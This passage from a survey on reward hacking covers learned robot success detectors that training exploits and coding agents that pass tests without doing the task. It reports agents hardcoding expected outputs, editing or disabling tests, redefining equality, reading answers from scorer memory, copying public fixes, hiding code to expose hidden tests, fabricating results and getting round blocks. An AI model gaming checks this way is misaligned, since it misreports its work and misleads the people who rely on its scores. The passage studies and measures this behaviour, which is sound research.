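These tasks were fairly easy to judge from a picture, but sock folding is harder. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) planned to let a robot practise folding socks unattended, then retrain it on the successful attempts. Hand-written rules about the sock's shape and area had false-positive and false-negative rates of around 20%. They then trained a classifier on the final images of 301 successful and 438 failed attempts, and it was wrong on about 15%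 of the validation images.

A 15% error rate is much better than guessing, but the robot succeeded only about 30% of the time. If errors were equally likely on successes and failures, 29% of the attempts that passed the filter would be failures. Some outcomes were hard even for people to label. In one common failure, the sock was folded twice, into a Z shape, which looked almost the same as a proper fold in camera images without depth information.

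Mirchandani and colleagues tried a shorter, stiffer sock and a table with more friction, but eventually switched to having the robot hang an oven mitt on a hook. For that task, a simple check of the colour of a few pixels and whether the gripper had let go was almost never wrong. They note that much earlier work also used tasks for which success was easy to detect. Published results in robot learning therefore look better than they would on tasks like handling laundry.

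The success detectors that Google DeepMind trained for RoboCat, a 2023 model that controls several kinds of robot arm, were about 90% accurate. The company used them to keep the robots running unattended, for instance to decide which task could come next, but not for RoboCat's reported results, which the detectors' errors could have inflated. RoboCat fitted wooden shapes into matching holes in 13% of attempts, but a detector that mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures would have counted about 20% as successes.

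A second detector may be able to find false positives that get into the training data. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, tested this in a simulator where a two-armed robot either passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg. Bedi shifted the objects slightly and varied their friction so that a scripted controller sometimes failed, and collected 500 attempts per task that a crude check of the robot's joint readings had flagged as successes. Of these, 47.6% were failures in the cube task and 31.8% in the peg task. These shares depend on how much Bedi disturbed the objects and how crude the check was, so they are not estimates of false-positive rates in real datasets.

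A detector trained on joint velocities found 97% of the false successes in the cube task but only 65% in the peg task. A detector that used the object's position and size in the final image found 99% in the cube task and 94% in the peg task, and rejected about 1% of the real successes. At those rates, filtering all 500 peg insertions flagged as successes would lower the share of failures from 32% to about 3%. Bedi warns that the joint-velocity results are optimistic, because they rely on differences of around one part in a thousand, which sensor noise would hide on a real robot. Cameras seem to be necessary for removing false successes, at least where a failure doesn't affect how the robot moves.

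### One detector for every task

Each classifier above judged a single task. More recently, researchers have trained large vision-language models to score any video against any instruction. These developers also have too few negative examples, because the large public collections of robot videos consist almost entirely of successful demonstrations.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned videos of successes into examples of failure by changing the instruction paired with a video or cutting the video off early. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove counts as a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot, and as partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. They scored each example from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion) and used about 45,000 of them for training. Including the manufactured failures in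 training reduced the average error of a smaller version of their model from 1.45 points to 0.85 across their benchmark.

The larger model, RoboReward 8B, had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models tested. GPT-5 mini came close with 0.69, and Gemini 3 Pro had 0.85. Errors varied widely between robots. On one set of videos of a two-armed robot, RoboReward 8B was off by 1.39.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on three kinds of verdict, using two tasks that were not in RoboReward 8B's training data. The figures are success rates over 20 trials.

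| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

They conclude that accuracy on recorded videos predicts how well training will go. In simulation, too, they found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success rate of the policy trained on it. That is good evidence that an inaccurate detector makes a bad reward. But they measured only the success rate, so the results don't show what happens in the attempts that still fail.

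Detectors have continued to improve on familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, October 2026) presents an open model that receives an instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. On 268 new recordings of a robot that was in its training data, its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, was 95.2%. Random errors multiply the training signal by *J*, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, or 0.90 here. On 459 recordings from other laboratories and robots, balanced accuracy was 78.2% and *J* was 0.56. The model Chen started from, before training on 52,598 robot episodes, did slightly better on these recordings, at 79.4%.

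Chen asked one person to label 200 videos that hobbyists and researchers had shared publicly, and for 65 of them the person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. A detector still outputs a score for such videos, even though the footage may not show enough to judge. When the model was given only the final frame, the chance that it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure fell from 0.89 to 0.78 on the unfamiliar robots. AutoEval, the unattended testing system described earlier, also judges only the final state, although a detector built for one fixed scene may need less context than one meant for any robot.

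Some of RoboJev's training labels were judgements on which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed, so RoboJev may have learned mistakes that both models make. Chen did not use RoboJev as a training reward. Its accuracy on recordings can't show how well it would work as one, because no policy had been optimised against it when the recordings were made.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues, whose *CRITICHACK* experiments supplied the drawer example in the discussion of the exponential tilt, ran the missing test. They trained robot policies against learned reward models and used a simulator to record what the robot actually did. The reward models never received the simulator's data.

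In the main task, a simulated arm had to open a middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it was already partly open. If the arm failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 millimetres, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure. All other failures formed a third category. The arm was controlled by a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Each training run consisted of 40 rounds of 126 attempts.

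The only reward was an estimate from Robometer, a 2026 model that learned partly from comparisons between robot videos. Robometer received the instruction and eight frames of the attempt, and estimated the probability of success at the last frame. As a control, Luo and colleagues gave the same starting policy the same amount of training with the same algorithm, but the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

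Before training, the policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and committed wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Over five training runs with Robometer as the reward, success rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Over five runs with the simulator's signal instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, an increase within the margin of error. Only the reward differed, so it caused the extra failures. A developer tracking only the success rate would have seen it rise from 17% to 27% and concluded that training was going well.

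Even these figures understate the problem, because an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. The share of all attempts that pulled the upper drawer out rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and by 5.0 with the simulator's signal.

Using RoboReward 8B as the reward had a similar effect, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6. Robometer's developers had already reported that RoboReward gives high scores to robots that act on the wrong object, and that training on those scores reinforces the behaviour. The procedure they recommend, which rewards estimated progress and ends an attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6, has the same fault. In a set of drawer attempts from Luo and colleagues' experiments, 89% of the wrong-object failures crossed this threshold, compared with 73% of the real successes.

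Luo and colleagues also traced the new failures, using a second starting policy that had already had some training on learned rewards. They compared outcomes from the same starting conditions before and after five more runs with Robometer. Ordinary failures became successes in 302 cases and wrong-object failures in 189. Far fewer cases switched between success and wrong-object failure, 45 in one direction and 50 in the other. The new wrong-object failures therefore came mostly from ordinary failures, as the policy learned to open drawers but sometimes opened the wrong one.

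The effect might have been confined to simulation, since the simulator's images don't look quite like real ones. Luo and colleagues therefore ran the policies on a physical robot arm, a Franka Research 3, without further training. They ran 120 trials for the starting policy and for each reward.

| Policy on the physical robot | Right drawer opened | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
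| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. The trials show that the learned habit carries over to a real arm, but all the training was in simulation, so they don't test what happens when a robot trains on real camera images.

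### How good overall accuracy hid the problem

A standard test of the reward model, Robometer, would not have revealed that it could barely distinguish successes from wrong-object failures. On the starting policy's own attempts, its AUROC, the chance that it scored a random success above a random failure, was 0.850, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. When only wrong-object failures were compared with successes, the AUROC was 0.539.

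The two numbers fit together exactly. The 512 attempts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Robometer ranked successes above the other failures with a probability of 0.914, because an arm that achieves nothing is easy to recognise. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

(72/424)·0.539 + (352/424)·0.914 = 0.850.

The overall figure would have been 0.76 even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, because it mostly reflects the easy failures, which training gets rid of. With the second starting policy, Robometer scored a random success above a random wrong-object failure only 37.2% of the time across about 21,000 attempts before, during and after training, but the overall figure was still 0.813. In 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

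The cause seems to be how the model handles the instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. Its scores depended on whether a drawer had opened, and hardly on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward 8B gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95 out of 1, even though RoboReward's training with altered instructions might have been expected to prevent this. Luo and colleagues recommend training on videos in which the robot performs the instructed action on a different object in the same scene. These are harder negative examples than a video of a pepper paired with an instruction about cleaning a pot.

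### A check before training

The exponential tilt implies that an outcome becomes more common when its average score is higher than the average for the attempts it competes with. On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so successes and wrong-object failures should both become more common.

A developer can compute these averages before any training, so the rule can be used to check a candidate reward in advance. The developer collects one batch of attempts from the starting policy, labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, scores them all with the candidate reward and compares the averages. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, this took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator, a person could label a few hundred videos by hand.

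Their second task was a harder test of the rule, which made different predictions for nearly identical scenes. The arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay beside it. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was used. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted trouble when a decoy of nearly the same red lay in the second position, but not when the two cubes swapped places or when training also included a blue decoy, which Robometer could more easily tell from the target.

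All three predictions held. In the first arrangement, training on Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on the simulator's signal eliminated them. In the other two, training on Robometer reduced them from 18% to zero and raised success to 88% and 84%. The same reward model helped or harmed training depending on how the cubes were arranged, so no single accuracy figure could have described it.

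The check's prediction was correct in all nine studies, which varied the task, the starting policy or the reward, and Luo and colleagues had made seven of the predictions before training. They also ran 20 smaller experiments in which training could only choose among fixed noise patterns or adjust the choice to the scene. Wrong-object failures grew in 11 of them. In two runs on the drawer task, success followed the familiar course of rising and then falling, as the policy concentrated on the highest-scoring noise patterns and wrong-object failures came to dominate.

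The check depends on someone naming the failure in advance. In a scene with two drawers, "acts on the wrong object" is a natural category to look for. But the arm in Singh's pushing task moved in a way nobody had anticipated, and if the starting policy never moves like that, one pass over its attempts contains no example to score. VICE still has an advantage in such cases because it collects negative examples during training.

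### Putting the other objects back

Several obvious remedies don't fix the problem once the check raises an alarm. Gentler optimisation only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also used Robometer to score each attempt under a second instruction that named the wrong drawer, and subtracted that score from the first. The difference still ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Giving no reward whenever an object that the instruction doesn't name had moved failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers too.

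The remedy that worked removes only the credit for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the software copies the simulator's state, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the frames again, and has Robometer score them. If the arm was told to open the middle drawer but opened only the upper one, the new frames show both drawers shut. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts, so the check predicted no growth.

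Training confirmed this. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator's own signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, success rose from 19% to 82% and no attempt stacked the wrong cube. On the physical arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on plain Robometer, and succeeded about as often. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from moving the objects back and not from the new images.

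Another reward that worked for Luo and colleagues used a small classifier trained on 384 drawer attempts labeled by the simulator. Many of those attempts came from policies already trained against a learned reward, so, as in VICE, the negative examples included the tricks that policies learn from such training. When the reward was the classifier's output multiplied by Robometer's score, the trained policies succeeded in 192 to 201 of 512 attempts, compared with 150 to 172 for Robometer alone. But the classifier needs labels for every new task, which general reward models are used to avoid.

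Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that holds the position of every object. A robot that learns on a real table has no such record, and nobody can refilm a real attempt as if the drawer had never moved. The method also doesn't correct false positives that involve the right object, such as a target cube that looks stacked from the camera's angle but isn't. The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, with between one and eight training runs per reward, and physical trials only for the drawer task.

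It is unknown how common these failures are across robotics, because the studies described here each used their own robots, tasks and definitions of failure, and there is no shared set of tasks for measuring how easily a policy can exploit a detector. Wan and colleagues found that researchers validate robot graders in three ways: by checking agreement with human labels, by measuring the performance of a policy trained on the grader, and by testing how the grader behaves when something searches for its errors. RoboReward's benchmark measures agreement on a shared set of videos. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error of the 22 models on that benchmark, but training on this model nearly doubled the rate at which a robot opened the wrong drawer.

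## How do coding agents pass tests without solving the task?

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a computer. It can often read the program that scores it, and the tests are frequently in the same folder as its work. It may also have access to the scoring code or even a copy of the answer. Agents have passed tests without doing the task by writing the expected answers into the program, fitting the program to the visible tests, changing the tests or their results, and copying an existing solution they found.

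### Writing in the expected answers

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build large programs from scratch, with one set of tests visible and another hidden. One task was to write a compiler for C, which translates source code into machine instructions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used a standard compiler already installed on the machine to get the visible test programs' outputs, and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" computed a fingerprint of the source code it received, looked it up in the table and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

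Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software around the agent kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the compiler and kept the table, a worse program that Codex had also written.

Agents can also special-case only some of the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents programming-contest problems with visible tests. In the three submissions where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, special-cased tests on a clearly stated problem, it covered only a few of them, and some of these submissions failed even the visible tests. A study that looks for hacks only among passing programs will miss these failed attempts.

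### Fitting the visible tests

A program can pass tests without solving the task or containing the tests' answers. GenProg, a system from around 2012 that evolved code through random changes, once had to produce a program that sorts a list. Gabor and colleagues recount that it returned an empty list, which passed because the grader checked only that the output was in order.

The failures of today's agents are less absurd and harder to spot. Another SpecBench task was to build a database that answers SQL queries. Agents often wrote separate code for each command, which passed every visible test because those tests exercised the commands one at a time. The hidden tests combined commands, for example by joining two tables and then grouping the result. One such database passed 35% of them. The agent had built what the visible tests rewarded, and the parts didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues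 don't think the agent did this deliberately.

Gabor and colleagues found a related shortcut, which they call a heuristic solution. For example, a program might try every possibility for small inputs and return 0 for large ones because 0 is usually right. Claude Code submitted heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the clearly stated problems, compared with 0.7% for Codex. Three of the heuristic solutions also passed the hidden tests.

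An agent can also get this kind of pass deliberately. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, had to prepare data, train a small classifier and report its accuracy. The agent read the script that checks submissions and inferred that the script looks for three numbers in the report and for a model file, but never opens the file. It then submitted invented numbers and an empty file.

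### Changing the tests or their result

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that no correct program could pass, and told agents not to modify the tests. In one example from the appendix, Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly fixed a bug in a machine-learning library, but the fix failed an altered test. The model worked out that the test was wrong, reversed it and mentioned the change in its final summary. In another example, a test required a single error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 left the test alone and replaced the error code with an object that counts as equal to any string.

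METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had seen the same trick earlier in its tests. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) includes several examples from OpenAI's o3. When asked for a fast program, o3 returned an object that compares as equal to any correct answer and takes almost no time to compute. On a set of contest problems, it replaced the scoring function with one that always reports success and then submitted a trivial program for every problem.

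Not every edit to a test file is reward tampering. In several of Gabor and colleagues' runs, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script, always after its correct solution had passed. The researchers suspect that training had taught the agent to clean up after itself, and they classed the deletions as unwanted behaviour but not as reward hacking.

### Copying an answer within reach

In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to find the identifiers of certain events in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly took about eight commands. o3 instead listed the folder's contents, found the identifiers in a metadata file that the instructions didn't mention, and copied them out in two commands.

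In one of METR's tasks, the scorer computed the correct answer before calling the agent's program. o3 wrote a program that searched the scorer's memory for that answer and returned it. The program also disabled the function that made the scorer wait for the graphics processor, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly.

A more basic problem with benchmarks built from real bugs is that the fix is already public. Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, measured the effect in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Jain had another model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real repair tasks. The model reading them didn't know which runs had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's stored history for the later change that fixed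 the bug. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

Jain then removed the history, blocked most of the internet and ran the benchmark again. The score of Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. With the history and internet available, Opus 4.8 had passed about 55 of every 100 tasks with a copied fix, yet its score fell only 14 points when it could no longer copy. It could apparently have solved around three quarters of those 55 tasks by itself, so the share of tasks passed by copying can be much larger than the number of points that copying adds to the score.

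SWE-bench's maintainers have removed later changes from the project histories they distribute, but Jain's copies predated that repair. The fixes are still on the web, and agents have tried to get around blocks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub commands, agents tried others. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

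### What METR and the developers disclosed

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, but the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and those runs used different software around the model. The people METR paid to do the same tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

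The figures for o3 are probably too low. METR searched for hacks in two ways, by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having a language model read the runs. On runs of an older Claude model, both methods found the same two hacks, the language model alone found two more, and inspecting high scores alone found one more.

Later models still try to cheat. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to extract the grading criteria from the testing software in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks.

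By June, cheating had made one of METR's main measurements unusable. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. Sol had, for instance, hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used on the final one. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

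| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR usually counts a cheat as a failure, but a model that cheats on a task may still be able to do it honestly. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

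OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World, acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." In 2025, the company published more explicit evidence in notes its models wrote while reasoning during training. One note, which Rogero reproduces, reads "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports results on coding tasks chosen because they invite reward hacking. The older Claude Sonnet 4 failed held-out tests 5% of the time and triggered a reward-hacking classifier 14% of the time, while both figures were 1% for Sonnet 4.5. Gabor and colleagues, who compare these figures with their own, point out that Anthropic releases neither the tasks nor evidence of the classifier's accuracy, and that it is unclear whether the percentages cover all runs or only those that passed the visible tests.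 The improvement is large enough that the choice of which runs to count probably doesn't explain it, but outsiders can't verify the improvement.

The problem remained in later Claude models. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and looked for the encrypted answer key. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

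### Controlled measurements

None of these disclosures includes a rate that can be compared across companies. To get one, researchers have built tasks in which they know what an honest agent would do.

Hacks are hard to detect, so Zhong and colleagues made an honest pass impossible. They had a language model alter tests from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. In the one-off version, the model changes a single expected output, so a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. In the conflicting version, it keeps the original test that requires 4 and adds one that requires 5. The agent can read and edit the tests and has up to ten submissions. Its instructions are not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicts the task, so any pass violates them.

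On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the one-off contest problems, GPT-5 passed 2.9%. When the Claude models cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased inputs, redefined equality, or counted a function's calls so that it could return 4 on the first call and 5 on the second.

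EvilGenie uses the same source of contest problems, but most of its tasks are solvable. The agent works for ten minutes in a folder that contains the problem, most of the test cases and the script that runs them. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten tests per problem, watched for edits to the test files and had language models judge the code. A person then reviewed what these methods flagged. On 145 clearly stated problems, they confirmed reward hacking in one submission by Codex running GPT-5, three by Claude Code running Sonnet 4 and one by Gemini CLI. These totals exclude heuristic solutions.

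Thaman built longer tasks, such as reconstructing damaged files or tracing a fault through logs, that an agent can solve either honestly or by taking shortcuts. Software records every command and file access and sorts suspicious events into six categories, including leaked answers, tampering and skipped steps. A run can produce a correct result and still count as a hack. Across 13 models, the hacking rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. A manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms.

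SpecBench measures hacking indirectly. For each of its 30 tasks, Zhao and colleagues subtract the pass rate on hidden tests from the pass rate on visible tests, and they call the difference the reward hacking gap. The hidden tests add no requirements beyond the instructions, and a reference solution passes both sets. The tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Nearly all agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on the search method. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks with one over 25,000.

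A fifth benchmark, *BAITBENCH* (2026), plants known shortcuts in small machine-learning tasks with artificial data. Seven leading agents took them in 57.1% of runs.

| Study | Can the agent pass honestly? | What counts as a hack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | No | Any pass | GPT-5: 76% on altered SWE-bench tasks, 2.9% on altered contest problems |
| Gabor and colleagues | Yes, on 145 of 154 problems | Special-casing or changing the tests | GPT-5: 0.7%; Claude Sonnet 4: 2.1% |
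| Thaman | Yes | Any of six kinds of logged event | 0% to 13.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Visible minus hidden pass rate | Gaps of up to 100 points |
| *BAITBENCH* | Yes, but shortcuts are planted | A judged exploit | 57.1% of runs |

### Why the rates differ

Across several of these studies, GPT-5's reward hacking rate depends almost entirely on the situation, so a single rate for a model means very little unless the task is specified. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 hacked 0.7% of the clearly stated contest problems and four of the nine ambiguous ones, where the tests reject some valid answers. METR caught it hacking in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) on HCAST and RE-Bench. On the altered SWE-bench tasks, the rate was 76%.

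Much of the variation in hacking rates comes from how hard the tasks are to solve honestly. Thaman tested this by making the honest work longer while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. Successful honest agents needed a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions of his tasks, compared with 12 on the standard versions. The hacking rate was higher on the hard versions for all 13 models, rising from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude 4.5 models. The two Claude increases could each be due to chance, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a rise in all 13 models. In chains of linked tasks, hacking also jumped at the fifth step, the first where the agent can't check its own result because the grader uses hidden data. ImpossibleBench is the extreme case, because its tasks can't be passed honestly.

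How often agents cheat also depends on their access to the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the SWE-bench tasks fell to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Read-only access restored performance on the unaltered tasks and prevented agents from editing the tests, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still write code that special-cased the tests they read. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83% across all models, but it also raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

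Studies appear to disagree about whether stronger models cheat more because they define cheating differently. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheat more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Jain found that restricting access lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than a point on both benchmarks he used, but lowered Opus 4.8's by between 9 and 14 points. GPT models showed no such increase. Zhao and colleagues, however, found larger gaps between visible and hidden test results for weaker models. Finding an answer in a project's history or redefining equality takes skill, but a gap between visible and hidden tests can also appear because an agent isn't good enough to make the parts of a large program work together. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by hand, they found that most failures had this cause and deliberate exploits were rare.

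Their gap is therefore a poor measure of cheating, though it is a good measure of how far a visible score overstates the quality of the code. When they added visible tests that combine features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, as expected if the agent had lacked only the incentive to make features work together. But the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points.

### Did the agent know?

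A failed hidden test is weak evidence that an agent meant to cheat. In EvilGenie, 14 submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Gabor and colleagues read them and classified seven as reward hacks, three as heuristic solutions, and four as honest attempts that were too slow or had overlooked an unusual case.

Agents sometimes special-case tests because the task is flawed. Some contest problems have several valid answers, but the grader accepts only one, chosen arbitrarily, so an agent can hardly pass without special-casing. Claude Code did this on three of the nine ambiguous problems and Codex on four. One submission calculated the correct number and then special-cased the number of decimal places the grader required. Gabor and colleagues did not consider this a hack, but one of their automatic judges classified it as one.

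They raise a similar objection to ImpossibleBench. An agent that corrects a wrong test has disobeyed its instructions, but many developers would want the test corrected, and Sonnet 3.7 openly reported that it had done so. A case involving Claude Opus 4.1 is less clear. The task was to make a database library prefer new option names over outdated ones. Opus 4.1 wrote this correctly, failed the altered test, and then reversed the order of preference, explaining that the library should remain compatible with old code. Zhong and colleagues can't tell whether it invented the explanation to justify the change or had misunderstood the task. The altered test could have contributed to a misunderstanding, because it was evidence of what somebody wanted.

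An object that equals everything is much harder to explain innocently. METR also has direct evidence from o3. It showed the model the plan to take the answer from the scorer's memory and asked whether this adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted. Among Thaman's models with visible reasoning, 72% of the hacks came with an explicit rationale, which usually presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. These models could accurately describe what they were doing, but they varied in whether they regarded it as cheating.

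Clearer instructions did little to reduce hacking in two evaluations, which suggests that agents don't hack mainly because they misunderstand the task. METR tested o3 on a task where the model planned a hack in 16 of 20 runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the number at 16. Asking o3 to use only methods that the designer likely intended raised it to 19, and telling o3 that the work would help Alzheimer's researchers, who needed a solution without shortcuts, lowered it to 14. With 20 runs each, differences this small could be chance. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed validity lowered the hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid.

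In one of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated. On contest problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when the prompt told it to implement the function and leave the tests alone. The rate was 1% when the prompt also told it to stop and explain any flawed test, and not to shape the code around it. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. The effect was modest on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%.

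One possible explanation is that an agent told "do not cheat" can only score badly, while the stricter prompt gives it another way to finish. Zhong and colleagues tested a similar idea by letting agents submit a phrase that flags the task for a human and ends the run. GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Part of that drop occurs because an agent that has ended its run can't cheat later in it. Claude Opus 4.1 had the same option, but its cheating stayed closer to its old rate.

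## How often do tests and benchmark checkers accept wrong work?

How often agents cheat depends on both the agents and the tests. To measure the tests alone, a researcher can have a model write deliberately wrong submissions and count the tasks whose tests accept at least one. Rajan (2026) did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*.

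### Attacking the tests

The attacking model receives the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution (the fix the project's developers adopted). It is told to write up to three patches (code changes) that pass the tests without fixing the bug. SWE-bench's own harness then tests the patches the model is most confident about.

A patch that passes the tests may still be a correct fix, so Rajan compares each one with the reference solution, first as text and then by running both. For the second comparison, another model writes a short program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which inputs the bug report describes. A task counts as hackable if its tests accept any patch that behaves differently from the reference solution on at least one of these inputs.

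When Claude Sonnet 4 was the attacker, 25 of its 127 patches passed, covering 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was the real fix or a trivial rewording of it, so 11 tasks (22.4% of all those tested) were hackable. One wrong patch handled security certificates only if the files had the exact names used in the test.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, got the same instructions and hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%. Across the three runs, it hacked 35 different tasks, or 71%. The tests were the same throughout, so these rates depend on the attacker and the number of tries as well as on the tests. A better attacker may find more holes.

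The results also depend on what the attacker knows. When Rajan withheld the 30 lines of the reference solution, as would be normal for a model in training, Sonnet 5.5's average fell to 32.0%. It also submitted the real fix by accident more often. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 matched the reference solution, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see what to avoid. It described one of the 28 as a "minimal true fix". For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one, and the model may also remember fixes that have been public for years. An audit that counted every passing patch as a hack would report far too many hacks. Rajan made this mistake in the first version of the paper, from June 2026, which reported 28.6% where the November version reports 22.4%.

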